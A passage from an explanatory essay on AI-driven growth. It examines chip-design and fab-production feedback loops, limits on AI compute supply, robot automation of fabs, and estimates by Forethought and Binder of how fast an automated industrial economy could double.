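The historical ratio could also greatly overstate the benefit if AI takes over circuit design but makes little difference to manufacturing research. Published examples of AI help come almost entirely from circuit design, but much of Moore's law came from printing smaller transistors, which takes new materials, new machines and a lot of trial production. Automating 20% of hardware research means automating 20% of design and manufacturing research combined, including the work inside TSMC and ASML.

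### Bottlenecks and delays

The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so enough work on the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of work on the others. If AI does 13% of the tasks and AI labour grows a millionfold, output from labour rises about sixfold, since 1,000,000^0.13 is about 6. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would raise output by at most 15%, because the other 87% of the tasks would limit output, and the feedback would fade long before growth could become explosive.

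Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important but reply that automation will not stay at 13%. They show that explosive growth remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough to remove each bottleneck before it stops growth. This is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks rule out an explosion, but it makes the result much less surprising, because a modest amount of automation would no longer be enough. AI would have to keep moving into the tasks that are hardest for it.

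The equations also leave out delays. In them, every improvement in chips feeds back immediately, whereas real chips take years to design and produce. OpenAI started work on its Jalapeño chip in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025. It had working samples by June 2026 and plans the first deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming towards the end of that year. Even if AI had cut the roughly 16 months before tape-out to one night, large numbers of chips would still have taken about two years to arrive.

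Companies can shorten the time between new chips by working on several generations at once. A revised version of Jalapeño, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the fab in August 2026. But the AI systems that help design a chip still run on chips from years earlier, so the gains can't feed back as quickly as the six-year simulation assumes.

### The odds for each loop, and the room left

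Forethought also made very rough estimates of the chance that each loop would keep accelerating by itself once AI and any necessary robots did all of its work. The table shows these alongside Forethought's estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
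| Chip design | about 65% | about 10⁶-fold, of which 10²-fold with the current kind of chip |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The 65% looks low beside a central estimate for r of about 4, which suggests that the approaching limits of current chips reduce it considerably. The three chances are also linked. If they were independent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of the first two loops would accelerate alone. Forethought gives software and chip design together only a 75% chance, even though their values of r add up. It explains the link by saying that all the loops would be weak if extra intelligence didn't help research much. The two hardware loops would also both be weak if extra compute didn't make AI much more capable.

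The limit for software is the most speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ operations to train, 100,000 times its estimate of what a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would account for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven are a guess about how much more efficient than a brain a learning system could be.

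For chips, there is a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forethought estimates that chips approaching this limit would be about a million times as good as today's. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

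Forethought thinks current chips could still improve a hundredfold. That is between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years of progress at the old pace of Moore's law. Automated research could make those gains much sooner. After that, r for chip design would fall sharply unless researchers had a different kind of chip ready, which fabs would have to learn to make.

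## How much of chip making could machines take over?

A better chip design adds no compute until a fab makes the chips in quantity. To close the chip-production loop, machines would also have to run the fabs, build them, and make the equipment inside them. Modern fabs already run day and night with hardly anyone touching the chips. Most of the remaining human work is in construction, in making, installing and repairing equipment, and in finding out why chips fail.

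### From design file to data centre

A finished design reaches the fab as a file describing the chip's many layers of tiny shapes. For each layer, a machine draws the shapes with an electron beam on a plate called a mask, which works rather like a stencil. Software prepares the patterns, and other machines scan the masks for flaws. Specialists still judge which flaws matter and how to repair them.

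The fab then builds many chips at once on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. One machine lays down a thin film, another adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto it. Others etch away material, add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months. Carriers on ceiling tracks move boxes of wafers between machines, software routes each box, and each machine follows a stored recipe. Technicians clean and repair the machines. Engineers try to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by tracing faults to the step that caused them.

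In ASML's most advanced lithography machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and mirrors focus this light on the wafer. These machines take little labour to run but a great deal to build. ASML assembles them from parts that specialised suppliers make in small numbers, and engineers spend months installing and adjusting each one at the fab. The newest version, called High-NA, prints finer patterns and costs several hundred million dollars. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October call with investors, TSMC will adopt High-NA only in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. Adding capacity to make EUV machines is also slow. In July, an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) noted that ASML had just announced an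 expansion for 2028.

The next step is packaging. TSMC's main method for AI chips, CoWoS, places the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. Machines place and bond the parts, while people set up the lines and deal with faults. Most of the memory comes from other companies, which make the memory chips in their own highly automated fabs and then stack them.

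Server makers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and fit the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network cables. Machines solder the boards, but people do much of the final assembly. Data centres need few staff once they are running, but builders and electricians have to put them up first. A data centre can cost more than a fab. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, at $35 billion. The site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and as much computing power as roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

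A fab without workers would still depend on outside suppliers for materials and energy. TSMC warned in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that events in the Middle East would probably raise the price of certain chemicals and gases. It expected no near-term disruption, because it had stockpiles and several suppliers, and Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas to last at least through May.

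### Building the fab and getting it to work

Exyte, a construction company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, told an industry meeting in early 2025 that a large modern fab costs more than $20 billion and houses about 2,000 machines in a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres, Semiconductor Digest reported. Exyte said that building one takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If construction lasts 20 months, that is full-time work for about 9,000 to 12,000 people.

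The building accounts for only $4–6 billion of the cost of a $20 billion fab, and equipment accounts for most of the rest. Even if robots put up the building for free, the fab would still cost at least $14 billion. To make fabs much cheaper, machines would also have to take over the work of the equipment makers and their suppliers.

One very large fab in Taiwan took 20 months, according to Exyte. The usual time from permits and design to the first wafers is 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay partly to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock, which have little to do with skill. Robots could work through the night where the rules allowed it, but they wouldn't speed up permits.

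C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gives a longer estimate of two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to bring it up to full production. TSMC announced in April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, even though TSMC has brought that date forward. Before then, workers have to install the machines, connect each one to its power, gases and drains, and show that the whole sequence produces working chips.

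AI could probably shorten the last of these jobs. Fab machines record huge amounts of data about their own operation, and AI systems are quickly getting better at the kind of analysis needed to trace a fault through hundreds of steps. But a wafer takes months to finish. Engineers can inspect it along the way and test parts of the process separately, but they may still have to wait for the finished chip to learn whether a change to an early step helped. Ord describes the same problem of generation time for AI training, but chip engineers can't get a result overnight by rerunning the experiment on a smaller wafer.

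A completely new process takes longer still. TSMC estimates that A14, its next major process after the current 2-nanometre one, will take five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to high volume. By July 2026, A14 had a yield of close to 90% on a test memory chip, but volume production was not due until 2028.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed in building fabs mainly to experience. He said Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews build fabs every day and don't need it. A robot crew working from those drawings would therefore lack half the instructions, which the human crews already know.

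The same difficulty appears when people try to copy a fab. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, so few of its builders had the necessary experience. TSMC puts its newest process into production in Taiwan first, because the fab has to work closely with the researchers who developed it. Wei also said in April that the company was much more confident about Arizona than a year earlier, having learned a lot there, which suggests that written instructions alone were not enough.

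Wei often tells investors that there are "no shortcuts" in this business. He has an interest in saying so, since he heads the leading manufacturer, but one potential challenger seems to be starting to agree. Elon Musk's companies launched a chip-making project called Terafab in 2026, and by October they were discussing a partnership with TSMC. Wei's condition was that TSMC operate any shared fab.

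Unwritten knowledge also slows automation, since a technician who recognises a failing pump by its sound leaves no record for an AI system to learn from. Companies could collect this knowledge by filming the work, fitting more sensors and having experienced staff explain what they are doing. That would take time, because some faults occur only a few times a year. TSMC and ASML also have strong commercial reasons not to share the results. Simulation may make up for some of the missing knowledge. Blaschitz recommends building a detailed digital model of a fab and testing it before construction, which would expose mistakes that an experienced crew would know to avoid.

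AI might also use this knowledge before robots can. A system that had learned to diagnose a machine could guide an inexperienced technician through the repair. That would ease the shortage of skilled people, though fabs would still need people to do the physical work.

### How fast the supply of AI chips is growing

Epoch AI's widely used estimate is that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newer figures, from October and November 2026, show slower growth.

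| What Epoch AI measured | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | since 2022 |
| Capacity added each quarter | about 6-fold a year | 2023 |
| Capacity added each quarter | about 2.5-fold a year | since 2024 |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6-fold | latest year |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | latest year |

Epoch AI's 3.3-fold average includes the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, so about 2.5-fold is a better guide to the present. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The last row, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation. It is the most relevant figure for how many AI workers the world could run, and it grew much faster over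 the year than total computing capacity.

The supply of AI computing power can grow because each chip does more, because AI gets a larger share of what existing fabs produce, or because companies build new fabs. Only building new fabs requires the chip-production loop. Better chips account for part of the recent growth. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

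Another part comes from a shift towards AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. TSMC is also converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to its more advanced 3-nanometre process, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space for leading-edge work.

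These sources of growth will run out. Forethought points out that the share of chips going to AI can't rise above 100%, after which more chips require more fabs. TSMC's figures show roughly how near that limit is. If high-performance computing took over the rest of the company's business, its revenue from that category would rise by a factor of about 1.5. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that would take five months. TSMC also has little idle capacity. S&P Global (2026) put the utilisation of its fabs at 96.6% in the second quarter.

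The leading AI companies have a similar reserve in the compute they don't yet use. Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves someone else, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than total supply by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may hold so much that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production would then take dramatic economic changes, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

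New fabs are coming, but only as fast as the construction industry can build them. TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs should start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Japan and at another Tainan site in 2028. The company normally builds four or five fabs at a time and is now building or equipping about 20, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*. It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years combined. For 2027, analysts' average forecast is $75 billion and the highest published forecast is $90 billion, which would be increases of roughly 20% and 45% over 2026. That is very fast for heavy industry, but much slower than the recent growth in compute.

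### What limits supply now

TSMC can't yet meet demand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that the company was short of capacity for its two most advanced processes and for packaging. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

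Wei told investors that packaging capacity was so tight in July that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who might take on some of the work. This is one of the easier shortages to fix, since packaging needs less advanced equipment than wafer processing. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes industry talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, with waits of at least seven to nine months for equipment. Memory is also scarce. Higher memory prices have hurt sales of cheaper phones and computers, and Wei cited one memory maker's 86% gross margin.

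Chips also need data centres and electricity to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that in January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, not counting the power that servers and data centres use for other purposes. The International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of all data centres to roughly double by 2030. When an analyst on TSMC's July call asked about delays in building data centres and finding power for them, Wei replied that the company checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

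Automation would help with some of these limits more than others. Robots that could assemble transformers or lay cables would bring power to data centres sooner. But a grid connection also requires planning permission, studies of the effect on the network and agreement among several companies. AI can do the engineering for these but cannot grant the approval.

### What robots would have to do in a fab

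Robots have long done repetitive factory work, such as welding car bodies. Newer AI models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, are meant to let robots use camera images and instructions in ordinary language to handle objects they weren't programmed for.

Picking and packing parts is a natural early job for such robots because it repeats the same few movements, and a robot that misses a part can usually try again. In most of the human work in a fab, mistakes are harder to fix. A worker hooking up a new machine, for example, has to make about 50 connections, some of them for toxic or flammable gases. A robot that succeeded 95% of the time on each connection would get all 50 right only 8% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting them all right, it would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time on each one.

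That calculation slightly underestimates the robot, which could test each connection and redo the bad ones, as people do. But it would have to detect its mistakes reliably, and some can't be undone. Dropping a box could ruin 25 wafers that have been through weeks of processing, and a dropped tool can contaminate the inside of a machine.

Repairing an unfamiliar fault takes both diagnosis and manual skill. A language model that could also control a robot's body might do both. A robot that couldn't diagnose the fault could replace a part only after someone else had worked out which one.

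Fabs don't need human-shaped robots for all of this. The carriers on the ceiling tracks move wafers far more reliably than people would. Special-purpose machines should also work for other tasks that repeat often enough to justify building them. Repairs and construction are harder to automate this way because the task keeps changing.

### Which stages could go first

Machines will probably take over the computer-based work first, including preparing and checking masks, scheduling the fab, and much of the fault analysis. Chip design is already becoming more automated. Packaging and server assembly could follow, since both happen indoors and in large volumes, with parts that designers can reshape to suit robots. A company that assembles thousands of identical racks can also use that repetition to train its robots.

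Machines would take over routine maintenance in fabs later. Equipment makers could design machines with parts that a robot can swap, but a fab keeps its machines for many years, so people would still need to maintain the older ones for some time. Construction is even harder to automate, because every site is different, the work moves as the building grows, and even a very good robot crew would need tens of millions of hours of labour for each fab. Some of this work might move into factories that build large sections for assembly on site.

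Making and installing advanced fab equipment, especially lithography machines, seems likely to hold up the rest. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it makes so few that robots would get little practice. The work depends on unwritten skills at many suppliers, and one missing part can delay a whole machine. Equipment makers are not the main limit today, and TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it orders well in advance. But those plans assume that fabs take years to build. If robots could put up the buildings in a few months, orders for EUV machines would rise far beyond what ASML has planned for.

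An automated industry short of EUV machines could partly make up for the shortage by building more fabs that use older lithography machines. These machines use longer wavelengths of light and come from more than one maker. They can print usable AI chips, though with more steps, lower yields and worse performance for the same electricity. The industry would still need etching, deposition and inspection equipment from other specialised makers.

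## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

If machines could do all the work of making chips, fabs, power plants and more machines, including the construction and lithography work that looks hardest to automate, the chip-production loop would become part of a larger loop covering all of heavy industry. How fast that loop grew would depend mainly on how long a complete set of machines takes to build a second set. Most estimates that assume present technology put this at one to two years, after a slower start.

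### What changes when an economy can build its own workers

Today, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains unless somebody also adds workers. A common formula for output, Y, is

$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where K is the stock of buildings and machines, L is labour, and α is again capital's share of income. With α at 0.4, doubling K while L stays the same raises output by only 32%. The number of machines that wear out each year doubles too, so replacements take a growing share of output until nothing remains for expansion.

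If factories can also make robot workers, labor grows along with capital, and output can keep growing exponentially at a steady rate without new inventions.

Inventions would make robots and factories multiply even faster, as they once did for people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes a loop that helps to explain why economic growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years. More ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI could restore the loop, because more output would again support more workers, this time AIs. This is one of their three main reasons for thinking that growth might become about ten times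 as fast.

### From directed workers to very small machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganised factories and coordinated large projects. None of this needs better robots, so it could start soon after AI overtakes people at office work. Forethought estimates that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. Bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones would contribute about twofold, running every organisation as well as the top firms threefold, and moving office workers into manual jobs twofold.

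A tenfold gain is probably too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses much smaller figures in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the American statistics he cites, a factory that outperforms 90% of its industry produces about 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between factories comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. On these figures, better management would add about 15–20% to output. Forethought's threefold gap may measure something different, since a firm can raise its output per worker by buying more machines. At this stage the extra machines don't exist yet, and better advice won't get ten times as much steel from an existing furnace.

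In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the manual work, including making more machines. Many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so only the whole collection could reproduce, and no single robot would have to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of objects. Davidson and MacAskill call it "atomically precise manufacturing" in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. Small things tend to reproduce faster, as bacteria do, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass for taking in material. Nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind, so this stage is far more speculative than the others.

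Moderately smaller machines might help much sooner. An engineer commenting on Binder's third part estimated that a small self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks instead of a year. The largest gain came from making everything five times smaller, because most industrial processes then run about five times as fast. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions.

### How soon would the machines pay for themselves?

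Forethought makes two estimates of how fast robot factories would multiply at first. One is based on how long American manufacturing takes to produce output worth as much as its buildings and machines. Forethought gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of yearly output for 2022, but it must mean trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* shows that companies spent $124 billion on factory structures alone that year. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private capital other than housing at $33.7 trillion, of which $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16%.

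Dividing capital by yearly output gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. (Forethought prints this formula and the one for robots with the numerator and denominator swapped, but its answers use the correct order.) Forethought expects good direction by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. The 2.1-year figure leaves out the cost of labour, but Forethought thinks running the factories day and night would more than make up for this.

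Capital that pays for itself in T years would double in T × ln 2, or about 0.69T, if new machines started work immediately and all their output went into further machines. A payback time of 2.1 years would then mean a doubling time of about 1.4 years. Wear and construction delays lengthen the doubling time. A more serious problem is that much of what factories make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories. Factories also depend on mines, power plants and railways, whose capital is not included in the $5.4 trillion.

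The other estimate is for humanoid robots that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under good direction, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes that the robot factory exists. It includes only a small charge for the building and equipment, because the maker spreads their cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population doubles every year, one year's production must cover the cost of a second set of factories, so the charge is about ten times as large. Suppose the factory accounts for $10,000 of the original price. With a one-year doubling time, the charge rises to $100,000 and each robot costs $190,000. With a two-year doubling time, it rises to $50,000 and each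 robot costs $140,000.

Building quickly also costs more. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robots every five months would require new factories within weeks. Forethought thinks neither problem matters much if doubling takes about two years, so it raises its estimate from five months to between one and two years. It adds that AI could roughly halve that time, to about a year or less, if half the cost of a robot today goes to human design, management and other thinking.

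Forethought trusts this estimate less than the one from manufacturing. It states its overall conclusion as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. For comparison, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### A table of what every industry needs

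Both payback estimates use one part of the economy to represent the whole. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes all the suppliers. Binder assumes that AI can do human mental work and control robots well enough to do human manual work, with no other new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

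The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind can grow.

A two-industry example shows the method. A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory builds 2 new machines a year and uses 3 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in ten wears out each year. The table shows the results after a year of dividing 100 machines between the two industries in different ways.

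| In steelworks | In machine factories | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Gain after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 160 | 53 | 43 |
| 60 | 40 | 240 | 80 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 320 | 40 | 30 |

The first row has too little steel, and the last has too few machines to use it. With 60 machines in steelworks and 40 in machine factories, the two industries match, and the stock of machines grows at 70% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the stock doubles in just under a year. This 70% is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest growth the economy can sustain with these methods.

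For many industries, the same condition is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. The matrix A gives the materials and energy that each unit of output uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital that each industry must have. The equation requires all output to go to these uses, leaving nothing for people to consume. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which every industry can grow at the same pace.

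The first part of Binder's series applies this to the 398 industries with suitable data, plus two new ones that supply robots and computing. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The next table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes everything above it.

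| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns, since robots could do maintenance quickly but machines would still need to cool down and have parts replaced. It could grow that fast mainly because it could reinvest so much of what it produces. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be little use without people to run them.

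Binder's article says that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This is about twice the 11 months in the second row, so the 20-month estimate seems to leave out construction delays and costlier fuel. The 26-month estimate in the last row includes both and assumes that people consume a little under half of output.

The article also says that robots and computing could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. But in its detailed results, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 if plants run for as many hours as they do now, or from 11 to 18 if they run day and night. An economy that doubled in 25 months would still grow far faster than any today. Plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so even a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case.

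The result does not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with less detailed tables for 18 rich countries. Doubling times range from about 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

### A slower start

These doubling times apply to an economy whose industries are already in the best proportions for growth, and America's industries are not. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Manufacturers would therefore spend the first few years building machines that make other machines.

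Binder's article estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because it is now so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would take longer because the industry is already large and power plants require a lot of capital. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

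The second part of Binder's series tests how much these figures depend on investment and construction. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. In a pessimistic case, with 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

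The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler model, investors build an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of national output every year, the whole economy doubles in about five years. With 0.1%, it takes about twelve, because the sector starts 130 times smaller and needs seven more doublings, at about a year each, to catch up. All these periods start when machines can already replace human labour throughout industry, not today.

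### Construction time, chips and prices

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Capital that starts work today came from the smaller economy that existed when construction began. If a is the growth rate with no delay and T is the delay in years, the actual rate g satisfies

$$g = a e^{-gT}$$

With no delay, the doubling time is about 10 months when a is 0.8. A one-year delay lengthens it to 17 months. Making every machine twice as productive then shortens it only to 11 months, compared with 5 months without a delay. Generation time therefore limits factory growth, just as it limits training runs.

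The table of doubling times assumes an average delay of six months before buildings become useful, and one month for equipment. The six-month average fits a factory that takes a year to build, because materials arrive throughout construction and so sit unused for half that time on average. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's economy doubles in about 18 months if plants run day and night.

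Fabs are a harder case because TSMC expects each one to take three to five years from the start of construction to full production. One commenter on the first part of Binder's series thought advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that building more fabs could make up for the long wait. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

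His reply works for ordinary chips, but a product that makes up a small share of total cost can still be hard to produce in larger quantities. ASML's lithography machines are a tiny part of the economy, yet nobody can make the most advanced chips without them. Another commenter suggested using older kinds of chip, but these need more silicon and electricity for the same computing, and the tenfold cost increase shows that this could slow growth considerably.

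The tables also record dollars at 2017 prices, and cheap robot labour would change nearly every price, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, the stock of machines would still grow at 70% a year, because that figure depends only on tonnes and machines. Price changes would affect Forethought's robot estimate much more, because it uses present wages to value a robot's work, and those wages would fall once millions of robots were competing for the same jobs.

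Binder's result is not as independent of prices, because each industry makes more than one product. A dollar spent on "machinery" can buy a conveyor belt or part of a chip-making tool, and the calculation assumes that rapid growth needs the same mix as in 2017. It also leaves out trade, which amounts to assuming that American industry could make the equipment it now imports, including ASML's machines, for about what those imports cost today. One commenter on Forethought's podcast with Binder thinks his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

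### Energy and minerals

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Switching to clean electricity would therefore slow growth substantially. In Binder's model, which includes robots and computing and assumes plants run day and night, the economy doubles in 11 months with present fuels. Doubling takes 17 months with nuclear power at the costs he projects for 2030, and 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Adding the usual construction delays would raise the solar figure to roughly 21 months. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed,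 so a solar economy would probably take even longer to double. He puts doubling times without fossil fuels "closer to two years than one".

Metals are less of a constraint. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost has little effect on growth. Copper is the most important of the bulk metals. The ore that miners dig contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, and each halving means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Binder expects copper mining to need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times the present size. Below about 0.1%, most copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is far more abundant and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

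The total supply of energy sets a clearer limit on how long growth could continue. People now use about 18 terawatts. In the fourth part of his series, Binder puts the output of solar panels covering all of the world's land at about 6,000 terawatts. That is about 330 times present use, or between eight and nine doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit within a decade unless it used energy much more efficiently, put panels at sea or in space, or turned to nuclear power.

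### Better methods and learning by doing

The estimates so far assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. The third part of Binder's series replaces these with other methods that already exist or once did. Automated companies would need no offices or driver's cabs. They would prefer cheap machines that wear out quickly, because over the 30-year life of a durable one the economy would, in theory, grow a billionfold. They would also bring back some old methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne, so it would be the better investment once labour was nearly free. Binder estimates that together these changes would shorten doubling times to between four and eight months.

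However, these figures do not include a switch to clean energy. In the fourth part, Binder combines some of the same changes with a grid powered by present-day solar panels, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. The switch more than cancels the gain from those changes, since 2017 methods with present fuels give a doubling time of 11 months.

Manufacturers also learn as they produce more. An experience curve shows how much the cost of a product falls each time production doubles. Forethought collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. The estimates are about three for the economy as a whole, two to ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips under Moore's law. An investment company estimates one doubling for robots but published no data to support this figure. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their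 growth rate doubles.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, therefore take 5.25 years instead of nine.

| Growth rate doubles after | Years for 9 doublings | Years for 15 doublings |
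|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 15 |
| Every 5 doublings | 7 | 8.8 |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Every doubling | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a little learning makes growth faster than exponential, and mathematically it would reach infinity by a fixed date. Industry would reach the limit on energy first, since that limit allows fewer than nine doublings from its present size without large gains in efficiency.

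Cheaper robots alone would not produce this acceleration. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and even free labour would shorten the doubling time by only about a month. To double the growth rate, the economy would also need to halve the capital it takes to make steel, machinery, buildings and electricity. Binder finds that the fastest possible growth rate with American methods has instead more than halved since 1947, because companies mostly learned to replace workers with machines, which lowered their costs but increased the capital used per unit of output. AI could research methods that save capital instead, but the historical experience curves are weak evidence of how fast it would succeed.

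### Flies, rats and solar panels

Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest doubling that might ever be possible. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double within days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and can respond to what they sense, so Forethought concludes that machines able to rebuild an economy might also double in days or weeks.

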